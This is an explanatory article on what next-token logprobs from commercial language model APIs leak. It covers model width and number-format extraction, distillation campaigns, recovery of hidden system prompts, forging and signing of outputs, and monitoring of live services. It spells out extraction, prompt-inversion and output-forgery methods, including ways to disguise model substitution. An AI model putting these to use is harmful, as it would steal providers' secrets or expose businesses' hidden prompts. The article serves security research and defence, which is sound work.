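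The customer sends each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times and records every returned token and its logprob. Different prompts yield different tokens, which leaves gaps in the table. NightVision repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of gaps until none remain. The remaining tokens are those the model produced at least once after every remaining prompt. This "common set" replaces the full vocabulary used in the 2024 method. It must contain more tokens than the model's width, or the customer cannot determine the width from the table's rank.

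The last requirement means that the method needs many samples. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens, all equally likely, and the common set must contain 4,096 of them. By the formula that Ellis and colleagues prove, getting these tokens to appear after every one of 20,000 prompts takes about 450,000 samples per prompt, most of which repeat tokens already seen. Deleting awkward prompts reduces the number somewhat, but real distributions are less even than this one, which increases it.

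Reading the width from the table is also harder than it was in 2024. The singular values of complete outputs drop sharply at the width, whereas those of the common set decline smoothly into the rounding noise. NightVision takes the point where the curve of singular values bends most, within a range set by two landmarks on the curve, and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128. This rounding is reasonable because designers usually choose such widths, but it also makes exact matches more likely.

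Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 models with published weights and widths from 576 to 4,096. The estimates were off by 23% on average. Twelve were within 10%, including four that were exactly right. The average error was lower for mixture-of-experts models, at 9%.

The 23% average understates the method's error on larger models, where accuracy matters most, because it includes small models, which are easier. For models from about 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, the average error in width was around 40%, even with the full budget of about 800 billion tokens. The worst estimates for ordinary models were off by 49% to 64%. One likely reason is that the budget was too small for the larger widths. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, both landmarks fell well below the true value, so the method could at best give a lower bound. The largest commercial models are probably wider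 than any model in the test.

Even an error of 23% would be too large to settle the dispute over whether gpt-3.5-turbo's width is 4,096 or 4,608, since the two figures are only about 12% apart. The error grows when the width is used to estimate a model's size, because the number of parameters rises roughly with the square of the width. A width estimate that is 23% too high gives a parameter count about 50% too high.

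NightVision also estimates the number of layers, from the time the API takes to respond. Before a model generates its first token it has to process the whole prompt, and for long prompts this takes up most of the waiting time. Ellis and colleagues approximate the time as

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt in tokens and d the width. They find the constants α and β by timing open models whose L and d they know. They then time the target model on prompts of various lengths, insert their estimate of d, and solve for L. The width and the number of layers together give a rough parameter count.

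This part needs only about 10 million tokens, but it is imprecise. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of layers and parameters were off by around 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true width. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. The recent Qwen 3.5 family needed a different β from the others, and an outsider would not know in advance whether a secret model does too. The researchers ran the models themselves and say they have not tested the timing method in varied serving environments. On a live service, queues and unknown hardware would add to the uncertainty.

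### What NightVision would cost

The median budget was about 400 billion tokens. Ellis and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of 30% or less costs 12 to 190 times as much as the version of Carlini's attack that uses one logprob and a logit bias.

Most of these tokens are in the prompts. The full budget of 800 billion tokens covers a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts, or 40 tokens per call. About 31 of those 40 are the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, and only one is output. At that rate, a median run makes about 10 billion calls.

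Chauvin and colleagues price their own queries at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which they give as GPT-4.1's rates. At those rates, a median run would cost about $1.3 million, compared with a few hundred dollars for the 2024 attack on gpt-3.5-turbo. At a steady 1,000 calls per second, the run would take nearly four months.

About nine-tenths of the bill pays for sending the same short prompts repeatedly. If a provider charged for the prompt only once per large batch of samples, the cost would fall towards $120,000. Better prompts might reduce it further, and Ellis and colleagues think more efficient attacks may exist. But a provider could easily notice a customer who sends the same five meaningless characters half a million times.

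It is also unclear whether the method would work on a commercial API. The API would have to let the model produce very improbable tokens and report their logprobs. A setting called top-p can prevent this by limiting sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that OpenAI's newer models used to reject any top-p value except 0.98, and suspects that OpenAI may still apply this value silently. If so, the tokens that make up the last 2% of probability would never appear, and after one of NightVision's prompts these could be a large part of the vocabulary.

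### Reading the number format from a single reply

A model's width is now expensive to measure, but Zhang and colleagues showed that 20 logprobs from a single query reveal the number format in which the model computes its logits.

Computers store such numbers with limited precision, which depends on the format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and BF16 uses 16. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, while neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.000002 apart. Logits computed in BF16 therefore fall on a coarse grid. The logprobs do not seem to fall on this grid, because the softmax subtracts the same constant c from every logit, and c can be any number.

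The method searches for a constant that puts the logprobs back on the grid. Suppose an API returns −0.3067, −1.9317 and −5.3692. Adding 20.4317 to each gives 20.125, 18.5 and 15.0625, which are all valid BF16 numbers. If the logits had been in FP32, any constant would be very unlikely to move all the values onto the coarse grid at once. Three values might line up by chance, but 20 practically never will. The search has to try actual constants rather than just compare the gaps between logprobs, because the grid's spacing depends on the size of the number. Between 8 and 16, for example, BF16 numbers are only 0.0625 apart.

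Zhang and colleagues report that the method reliably distinguishes FP32, the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16, and the 8-bit format FP8. On commercial APIs, they found FP32 logits for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and for Google's Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These are the formats of the logits, and a provider may store the model's weights in a different one.

The March 2024 restrictions do not prevent this, because the method needs neither logit bias nor repeated queries. The method is harder to use with an API that returns only one logprob per token. A customer could collect 20 values by sampling the same prompt many times, but Chauvin and colleagues found that logprobs fluctuate between identical requests, so the values might come from slightly different lists of logits.

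Removing logprobs altogether would stop both NightVision's measurement of width and the number-format test, but outsiders could still learn something about a model's size from its text output. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Bojie Li, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), that uses obscure factual questions a model can answer only from memory. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so the share of correct answers indicates the parameter count, once the method has been calibrated on open models of known size.

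## How much harm does the leak do?

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability, but they write that learning a model's output layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. They worry mainly about what the theft could lead to. Finlayson and colleagues think the leak's benefits outweigh the harm to providers. Which view is right depends on what an outsider could do with the model's width, output layer or full outputs that they couldn't do with text alone.

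### What the width is worth

A model's width gives a competitor a clue to its size, and so to what it costs to run. OpenAI evidently saw some value in keeping widths secret, since it asked Carlini's group to withhold those of models still on sale. The secret seems to lose its value once a model is retired, because the group was free to publish the widths of retired models.

Someone who measures several models from one provider also learns how their sizes compare. OpenAI's babbage is twice as wide as ada. If both had the same number of layers, babbage would be four times as large by Erdil's formula.

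In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) sorts AI companies' secrets into the models themselves, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She counts a model's architecture among the algorithmic secrets, which often fit into a few sentences and which researchers frequently carry in their heads to new employers. The width is a small algorithmic secret. By comparison, the intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology.

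### Could a thief get further than one layer?

Carlini and colleagues stress that their attack was the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer. Earlier attacks of this precision recovered either a whole model or nothing. If part of a production model can be extracted, a later method might extract more.

The 2024 method works only on a model's last layer. It finds that layer by noticing that the outputs fill only a flat subspace, because a plain matrix multiplication stretches a short vector into a much longer one. Someone who has extracted the output layer can turn any full output back into the hidden vector that produced it, scrambled by the same unknown matrix G, but can't then repeat the method on the layer before. The earlier layers of a transformer pass along vectors that all have the same length d, so there is no similar bottleneck to detect. They also contain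 non-linear functions, so their possible values don't form a flat subspace. Carlini and colleagues say that a single non-linearity is enough to break the attack.

Later work has not overcome this obstacle. Finlayson's group improved recovery of the last layer in 2025, and NightVision estimates the number of layers from response times, but neither method recovers any weights from deeper layers.

The layer might still help with other kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn how a provider's fine-tuning service works by checking whether the last layer changes when the provider trains a model further on a customer's data. They leave such uses to future work.

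Finlayson and colleagues describe a more specific use of the leak, which is finding tokens that the model can never rank first. Token 1 is such a token in the toy model from the first section, where the weights are 1, 2 and −1. Its weight lies between the other two, so token 2 has the highest logit whenever h is positive, and token 3 has the highest whenever h is negative. In a real model, this happens to a token whose row of weights lies inside the shape that the other tokens' rows span, and anyone who knows the model's image can identify it. Prompts that call for such a token could make the model behave unexpectedly. The practical risk looks small, since Grivas and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models rarely have such tokens.

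### How much of the model is exposed

The output layer of LLaMA 7B has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 131 million weights, or 1.9% of the model. LLaMA 65B has the same vocabulary and a width of 8,192, so its output layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model. The share falls because the output layer grows in proportion to the width, while most other parts of a transformer grow with its square.

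A larger vocabulary raises the output layer's share of a model's parameters. If gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and about 7 billion parameters, its output layer has about 410 million weights, nearly 6% of the total. The share would be lower if the model is a mixture of experts with several times as many parameters.

These percentages slightly overstate what an outsider learns, because the matrix G remains unknown. For LLaMA 7B, G has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, so the extraction determines about 114 million numbers instead of 131 million. For the 65B model, G accounts for a quarter of the layer.

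The exposed weights are also of little use without the rest of the model. The output layer only converts the final hidden vector into token scores, and the earlier layers do the computation that produces that vector. A competitor cannot build the output layer into another model, because that model's hidden vectors would not fit it. Having this layer gives nothing like the benefit of stealing the complete file of weights, which for today's leading models probably takes up several terabytes. According to Toner, a thief with the complete file gets all of the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

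### Does it matter if known attacks get cheaper?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width does not let a competitor fully recover the output layer or improve its own model. That argument is sound. They also argue that full outputs are unlikely to do damage, because such outputs help only with two known threats, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs and reconstructing hidden prompts. They say their method only makes these more efficient.

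This second argument is weaker. Often a system is safe only because attacking it takes too much time or money. Anyone can in principle guess a password, for example, but guessing a good one takes too long. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, knowing the image makes each further full output about 24 times cheaper to obtain. That saving is irrelevant if the attack was already cheap or remains far too expensive, but it matters a great deal in between.

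### Distillation with and without probabilities

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Disputes arise when a competitor distils a company's model without permission.

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015. In its original form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so logprobs could help. If the teacher continues "The ship sailed into the" with " harbour", the text shows the student one acceptable word. The probabilities also show that " port" was nearly as likely and that " sandwich" was not. According to Toner, distillation of language models now commonly means the simpler method of prompting a model and using its replies as training data.

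Full probabilities are a very expensive way to distil a model, even with the shortcut. Finlayson's estimates imply a price of about $5 per million calls, so the 800 calls for one full output, which gives the probabilities at a single position in a text, cost about $0.004. A million positions would cost $4,000 with the image and about $100,000 without it. A million tokens of plain text from GPT-4.1 cost $8 at OpenAI's standard price, which is lower than the rate Chauvin's group used. On OpenAI's restricted API, where a full output takes about 15,000 calls even with the image, a million positions would cost around $75,000. The true costs of full outputs would be higher, because the price per call assumes a prompt of only a few tokens.

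A distiller can also get probabilities without extra calls from an API that returns the top 20 logprobs for every token of the reply. Most of the plausible alternatives, such as " port", will be on that list, so the leak adds only the long tail of improbable tokens. OpenAI does not seem to have considered the list a serious danger in March 2024, since its API was returning 20 logprobs instead of 5 the day after the company restricted logit bias.

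### What distillers take from text alone

The campaigns that AI companies have reported since then used ordinary replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

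The distillers collected text from Claude to copy its skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data for reasoning. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training.

Google and OpenAI have made similar reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before users see it. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and the aim was apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using "new,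 obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences.

The number of exchanges has grown since. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, ThePrint reported that September. Carlini's group needed fewer than 40 million queries to measure the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model. Attackers who can send queries on Alibaba's reported scale could make the same measurement, but it would give them one number, while using those queries to collect text would give them millions of training examples.

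The lack of logit bias protected Claude from the 2024 method but did not deter the distillers. A provider cannot stop all distillation by controlling its own API, because developers also buy logs of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps the companies that do it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues thought that distilling a model was generally no more cost-effective than training one's own. Anthropic now says that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. Anthropic is not neutral, since the post making this claim also cites distillation campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA took a view similar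 to Anthropic's in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, and China called the claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thinks they get at least some benefit from it, but she considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She says that public information does not show how large the benefit is.

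It is even harder to say what logprobs would add to that benefit. None of these reports mentions them, and the distillers' behaviour shows only that text alone is worth stealing. At an average of 500 tokens per reply, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report would have produced 8 billion tokens. Collecting full probabilities for all of them with the image would have cost about $32 million. Top-20 lists would have cost nothing extra on an API that offers them, so a provider worried about distillation has more reason to limit those lists than to hide its output layer.

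Distillation mostly harms the provider. Google says that it does not typically put average users at risk, because it does not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the service. A possible exception is Anthropic's allegation, reported by ThePrint, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude, including some with sensitive information, to use the responses as training data. If this is true, those customers were harmed through text, not logprobs.

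### Recovering a hidden prompt

The leak more directly affects hidden prompts, which may contain business secrets or private information. They belong to the company that built the service, which is often a customer of the model's provider.

Next-token probabilities reveal a hidden prompt because every earlier word shifts them a little. An instruction to discuss only cookery makes " oven" more likely, along with hundreds of related tokens, including ones that never appear in the reply. Morris and colleagues trained a second model on many prompts, each paired with the probabilities that followed it, and then used it to reconstruct unseen prompts from the probabilities alone. For Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts word for word. The other reconstructions were often close, with an average score of 78 out of 100 for how well the recovered tokens matched the true ones.

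The 24-fold saving could matter if the target is a closed model that the attacker cannot run privately, because the attacker must then pay to collect training examples from it. Reading the probabilities after one hidden prompt costs cents with or without the shortcut. If the second model needs 100,000 examples, collecting them at Finlayson's prices would cost about $10,000 without the shortcut and $400 with it. On the restricted API, it would cost roughly $185,000 and $7,500. In both cases, the shortcut would let a small team afford a project that otherwise needs a well-funded group.

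The low-rank structure also makes the attack more successful. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Morris and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that all of a model's outputs lie in a small subspace, so a linear map can compress a list of 100,000 probabilities into a few thousand numbers without losing information. The second model can then take in the probabilities from many consecutive steps of a reply instead of just one. This helps because some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the reply. An instruction about how to end an answer, for example, may have hardly any effect on the first word.

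With this method, Nazir and colleagues exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as the previous best methods. In one test, the exact recovery rate rose from 17% to 60%. They also report strong results on hidden system messages, which are harder to recover. Finlayson and colleagues were therefore wrong to suggest that their own findings would only make prompt recovery more efficient.

A limited number of services are exposed to this attack, though, because the attacker must be able to read probabilities from a model while someone else's prompt is in its context. A typical chatbot on a company's website returns only text, even if the API behind it offers logprobs. A service that passes the API's full response on to its users is at greater risk.

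Removing logprobs does not make hidden prompts safe either. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) cites two 2024 methods that recover prompts from a model's text replies, and considers an attacker who sees only one output. If the service runs a model with published weights, as Qwen's and DeepSeek's web services do, this attacker can run the same model privately to produce as many training examples as needed, without querying the provider.

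## How could the same leak show which model produced an output?

A language model's outputs all lie in a small part of the space of conceivable outputs, called the model's image. This restriction makes hidden prompts easier to recover. It can also identify the model, because different models' output layers produce different images. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a signature in 2024 that relies on this difference.

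### One output, two candidate models

In the toy model from the first section, with W = (1, 2, −1), the gap between tokens 3 and 1 is always −2 times the gap between tokens 2 and 1. A second model with W = (1, 2, 0) has logits h, 2h and 0, so the gap between tokens 3 and 1 is −h, the gap between tokens 2 and 1 is h, and the ratio is −1.

Suppose a service returns the logprobs −1.464, −1.964 and −0.464. The gap between tokens 2 and 1 is −0.5. Given that gap, the gap between tokens 3 and 1 would be 1 for a model with W = (1, 2, −1) and 0.5 for a model with W = (1, 2, 0). The actual gap is 1, so the second model cannot have produced this output after any prompt. The two models have only one output in common, the one in which all three tokens are equally likely.

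A coincidental match is far less likely with a real model. The earlier example had a vocabulary of 100,000, and 4,096 values of an output determined the other 95,904. An output from an unrelated model would have to match all 95,904 by accident.

The person checking does not need to know the prompt, because it affects only the amounts in the mixture. A provider therefore can't disguise a model with a hidden prompt.

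### The test on Pythia checkpoints

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. They took one output of the 70-million-parameter model at training step 120,000. For each candidate checkpoint, they collected enough outputs to span its image, found the mixture of them closest to the output in question, and measured the remaining difference.

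The output fitted only the checkpoint at step 120,000. The checkpoints immediately before and after it left a large remainder, as did those of similar Pythia models. This is a demanding test because neighbouring checkpoints are the same model with slightly more or less training. But it used a single output from a very small model, and the researchers had exact outputs because they ran the models themselves.

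Later work suggests that the image is even more sensitive than this. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) gave a Pythia model one additional training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. They then tested 100 outputs of the original model and found none for which the updated model could ever rank the whole vocabulary in the same order. An output inside the updated model's image would have passed this test, so one step was enough to move the image.

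### Telling kinds of update apart

Comparing images could also show what kind of change a provider has made. The logits are W × h. A new hidden prompt, or retraining only the earlier layers, changes h but not W, so the logits change but the image doesn't. A full fine-tune, which further trains all the weights, changes both W and the image.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If the provider applies it to the output layer, the correction is a product A × B, where A has only r columns, and r might be 16 or 64. The logits become

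(W + A × B) × h = W × h + A × (B × h)

The added part is a linear combination of the r columns of A, so the new outputs can extend beyond the old image in at most r directions, however many prompts the customer tries.

Finlayson and colleagues listed these inferences in 2024 but showed only that further training moves the image, and they left an efficient way of detecting LoRA updates to future work. A few months later, *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) supplied some of the missing evidence using Gemma, an open Google model with a width of 2,048. Yang and Wu trained several versions with LoRA, some with the correction in the attention layers, which come earlier in the network, and some with it in the output layer. They collected 300 outputs from each version and counted how many dimensions these added to the original image.

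| What the customer sees | Inference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update | Argument only |
| New logits, same image | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of some layers | Argument only for the prompt; for fine-tuning, Yang and Wu found no added dimensions after LoRA in the attention layers |
| Image moves in a few directions | LoRA update | Yang and Wu found 10 to 21 added dimensions after LoRA in the output layer |
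| New image | Full fine-tune | Finlayson and colleagues, on Pythia checkpoints |

The counts in the table leave out one dimension that the softmax constant adds in every case. The printed pseudocode also lacks a step. It counts every output outside the original image, which would give 300 for the versions with LoRA in the output layer. To reproduce the published numbers, it would have to add each new direction to the known image before checking the next output.

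Several of these inferences are harder to make on real services. OpenAI's API returned slightly different numbers for identical queries in 2024, so the model may be unchanged even if the logits are new and the image is the same. A LoRA update that doesn't change the output layer also looks like any other partial fine-tune.

A customer who sees a completely new image also can't distinguish an update from model substitution, which is serving a different model under the advertised name. Yang and Wu compared Gemma with a later version that had the same structure, and 3,000 outputs of that version added 2,052 dimensions, about equal to the model's full width. They concluded that Google had either fine-tuned the model extensively or retrained it from scratch, but they couldn't determine which from the count.

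### Comparing a service with an open model

If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can compute the model's image and check whether a service is running that model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this check to enforce licences. For example, a company might sell access to an open model as its own product even though the licence forbids commercial use. An auditor could detect this from a single output, even if a hidden prompt tells the model to give a different name.

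A match would be strong evidence that the company is selling the same model, because two independently trained models almost never have the same image. But the company may have fine-tuned the model slightly before selling it, so a mismatch proves little, and Finlayson and colleagues call the test one-sided. The company could also cause a mismatch by adding a little noise to the logprobs it returns.

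Yang and Wu designed their count of added dimensions for this kind of evasion. Their simpler test only measures an output's distance from the original image. On that test, Gemma with LoRA in the output layer was slightly further away than the later version of Gemma, so a lightly edited copy would have looked like an unrelated model. The count separated them clearly, with at most 21 added dimensions for the copy and 2,052 for the later version. The count should work less well against a company that fine-tunes the whole output layer, because even a small change to every weight can move the image in all directions at once.

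A developer that keeps its model secret can run the same test on a suspected thief's model, using its own copy of the output layer. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to prove who owns a model, classes the method as intrinsic fingerprinting, which identifies a model by a trait it acquired in ordinary training. Several other intrinsic methods compare the models' weights or internal vectors, which the developer can't see if the suspect offers only an API.

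### Comparing a service with its own past

Most commercial models have no published weights to compare with, but a customer can collect a service's image once and check later outputs against it. If an output no longer fits, the provider has changed the output layer. The customer can't tell from this check whether the original model was the one advertised, and won't detect updates that leave the output layer unchanged. The next section covers monitoring methods that also detect other changes.

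The API restrictions of 2024 affect these two uses very differently. Both need more values from a single output than the model's width, because a suitable mixture can match nearly any smaller set. For a width of 4,096, recovering that many values through OpenAI's restricted API takes about 15,000 calls, as calculated earlier, and costs less than 10 cents at the price per call that Finlayson and colleagues assumed. For a model with published weights, the check has no other cost.

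To compare a service with its past, the customer first has to collect the model's image. This costs about $7,600 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, and the customer has to pay again after every update to the output layer. Neither check is possible on APIs that don't accept logit bias, such as Anthropic's.

### Why a matching output is weak proof of origin

Someone who knows a model's image can forge outputs that lie inside it. For the toy model with W = (1, 2, −1), the forger only needs to know that the gap between tokens 3 and 1 is −2 times the gap between tokens 2 and 1. The forger picks any value for the gap between tokens 2 and 1, say 0.7, sets the other gap to −1.4, and scales the probabilities to sum to one. The resulting logprobs, −1.182, −0.482 and −2.582, pass the test although no model computed them.

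Suppose a company charges for an expensive open model but runs a cheap one. It could hide the switch by automatically moving each of the cheap model's outputs to a nearby point in the expensive model's image before returning it. Finlayson and colleagues moved outputs between open models in this way in their 2025 paper, to show that the image does not protect against imitation. So checking the image works best against a company that is careless or does not expect to be checked.

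### The ellipse signature

The 2025 paper proposes a signature that is much harder to imitate, based on the ellipsoid described earlier, which the paper calls an ellipse. The output layer stretches the sphere of normalised hidden vectors into this ellipsoid, so a model's outputs lie on a specific surface inside its image. A forger who knows only the image will almost certainly miss that surface.

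A model of width 2 might have hidden vectors of length 1 and an output layer that triples the first entry and leaves the second alone. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) then becomes the point (1.8, 0.8). To check an output, the verifier undoes the stretching and measures the length. Here that gives (0.6, 0.8), with a length of 1. If a forger makes up the point (1, 1), undoing the stretching gives (0.333, 1), with a length of 1.054, so the verifier rejects it.

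Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS) and on an earlier checkpoint of Olmo 2. They first moved each model's outputs into the images of the other models, so that the older test could not tell them apart. Then they undid the stretching and measured how far the lengths were from 1. The model that had produced an output always gave lengths closest to 1, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the neighbouring Olmo checkpoint.

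This check works with a single position in a reply, and the verifier needs neither the prompt nor the model's earlier layers. The provider does not have to add anything, because almost all current language models already normalise the hidden vector before the output layer.

### What it would take to copy the ellipse

The only known way to forge outputs at will is to work out the ellipse from many genuine outputs, and the cost of doing so rises steeply with the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of those outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 rates. They also timed their fitting program on ellipses with 8 to 256 dimensions, using 64 processors, and extrapolated the times to larger models.

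| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Price of the outputs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years as published; about 8 months by the same curve |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | up to 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 | about 540 years by the same curve |
| Llama 3 70B, as a stand-in for a closed model of its size | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million at GPT-4 Turbo's rates | 16,167 years |

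The published time of four years for babbage-002 appears to be a mistake. Four years fits a width of 2,048, the width of the older babbage model, while babbage-002's width of 1,536 gives about eight months. A determined attacker could copy babbage-002's ellipse in that time for about $1,000.

The larger figures are rough, because the curve extends to a width 32 times greater than any the researchers timed, and they intended it only to give an intuition. A company might also reduce the time by dividing the work among thousands of machines, but this is difficult because the best known method needs memory that grows with the fourth power of the width. At a width of 4,096, it must store some 280 trillion numbers, or about two petabytes. The prices are probably too low for today's API, since they are based on customers being able to use logit bias to read any token's logprob.

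Finlayson and colleagues point out that the difficulty grows only polynomially with the width. Cryptographic systems aim for difficulty that grows exponentially with key length, so that users can stay ahead of faster computers by making the key slightly longer.

### A protocol for checking outputs

If copying the ellipse is impractical, a provider can use it like the secret key in a message authentication code, a standard tool in cryptography. In this scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tags match.

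Finlayson and colleagues propose a protocol in which the ellipse is the key and a list of logprobs is the message. The exact position of the logprobs on the ellipse serves as the tag, so there is no separate one. The provider gives the ellipse to a verifier, who can check any list of logprobs without seeing the rest of the model.

In one imagined scenario, a law requires providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. A user who receives a harmful reply sues the provider, and the provider denies that its model wrote it. The third party checks the logprobs that the user saved and reports whether they came from the model.

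The protocol checks each position of a reply separately, so a cheat could splice genuine outputs from different conversations into a reply the model never gave. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep a database of every output, though this might be too expensive. They also suggest that the verifier could use the prompt-recovery methods described earlier to check whether the logprobs late in a reply fit the words at its beginning. If they do not, someone has probably tampered with the reply.

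With a shared key, anyone who can check outputs can also forge them, so a court would have to trust the third party not to do so. Customers also can't check outputs themselves. The user in the example would need to have saved thousands of logprobs per token, which no ordinary chatbot provides. With fewer logprobs per token than the model's width, the verifier can sometimes show that an output did not come from the model, but can't confirm that it did.

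Finlayson and colleagues accept that an ordinary message authentication code would give stronger guarantees, but they prefer the ellipse because the provider does not have to change its API. That advantage mostly disappears in their own example, where the law already forces the provider to cooperate and could require it to sign its replies instead. The ellipse would be more useful for tracing outputs that the provider never meant to sign, as long as someone outside the company has the key.

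### Signatures without probabilities

The method in the 2026 paper uses only the order in which a model ranks the tokens of its vocabulary, not their probabilities. This order can help identify a model because a narrow output layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. Rankings are a coarser signature than logprobs, however. Both toy models can rank the tokens only as 2, 1, 3 or as 3, 1, 2, so rankings cannot tell them apart, although one list of logprobs can.

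Rankings distinguish larger models, but the customer needs a long list. The researchers tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against a version of the same model trained further to follow instructions. Ruling out that version required at least the top 2,481 tokens, and a single check took two to three minutes.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding an output layer that matches a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof covers the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard a typical case is. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and a width of 64, fitting a new output layer to more than 50 rankings generally failed. Three attempts with 48 rankings succeeded, but none of the resulting layers could reproduce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

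The 2026 paper also narrows the claim made for the ellipse. The 2025 paper defines forgery as producing a new output that passes the check, but it shows only that copying the ellipse is difficult. According to the later paper, whether someone could forge outputs without copying the model's parameters is an open question for both signatures. One forgery is trivial for models that add no fixed vector after normalisation. Their ellipse is centred on zero, so reversing the sign of every centred logit gives another point on it. The result passes the check, but it is useless for imitating a reply because it makes the model's least likely token the most likely.

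## Do outside checks catch changes in live services, and do they need probabilities?

A customer who has stored a model's image can notice a new output layer, but many changes to a live service don't alter that layer. In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the cause was three separate faults in the software that serves the model.

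The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made the fault worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. The third came from a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, which sometimes dropped the most likely token from consideration.

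Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August and was still releasing fixes in mid-September. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Other changes happen outside the model. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. According to public statements they cite, rogue employees caused two and a bad update caused the third. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product caused the problems and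 did not affect the API or the model's weights.

### Logprob tracking

In logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues look for changes in a service by repeatedly sending it the prompt "x", requesting a one-token reply, and recording the top-k logprobs that come with it.

GPT-4.1's logprobs for this prompt fluctuated around a steady average for two weeks. Servers process requests in batches, and both the other requests in the batch and the chip that handles it slightly affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares averages instead of single results.

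The customer collects, say, ten answers now and ten later, and averages each token's logprob within each group. If a token is missing from an answer's list, the customer uses the lowest logprob on that list, because the missing token's logprob cannot be higher. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two groups' averages for each token, averaged over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens appear. The first averages −1.20 in the early group and −1.30 in the later one, and the second averages −2.00 and −1.94. The absolute differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the statistic is 0.08.

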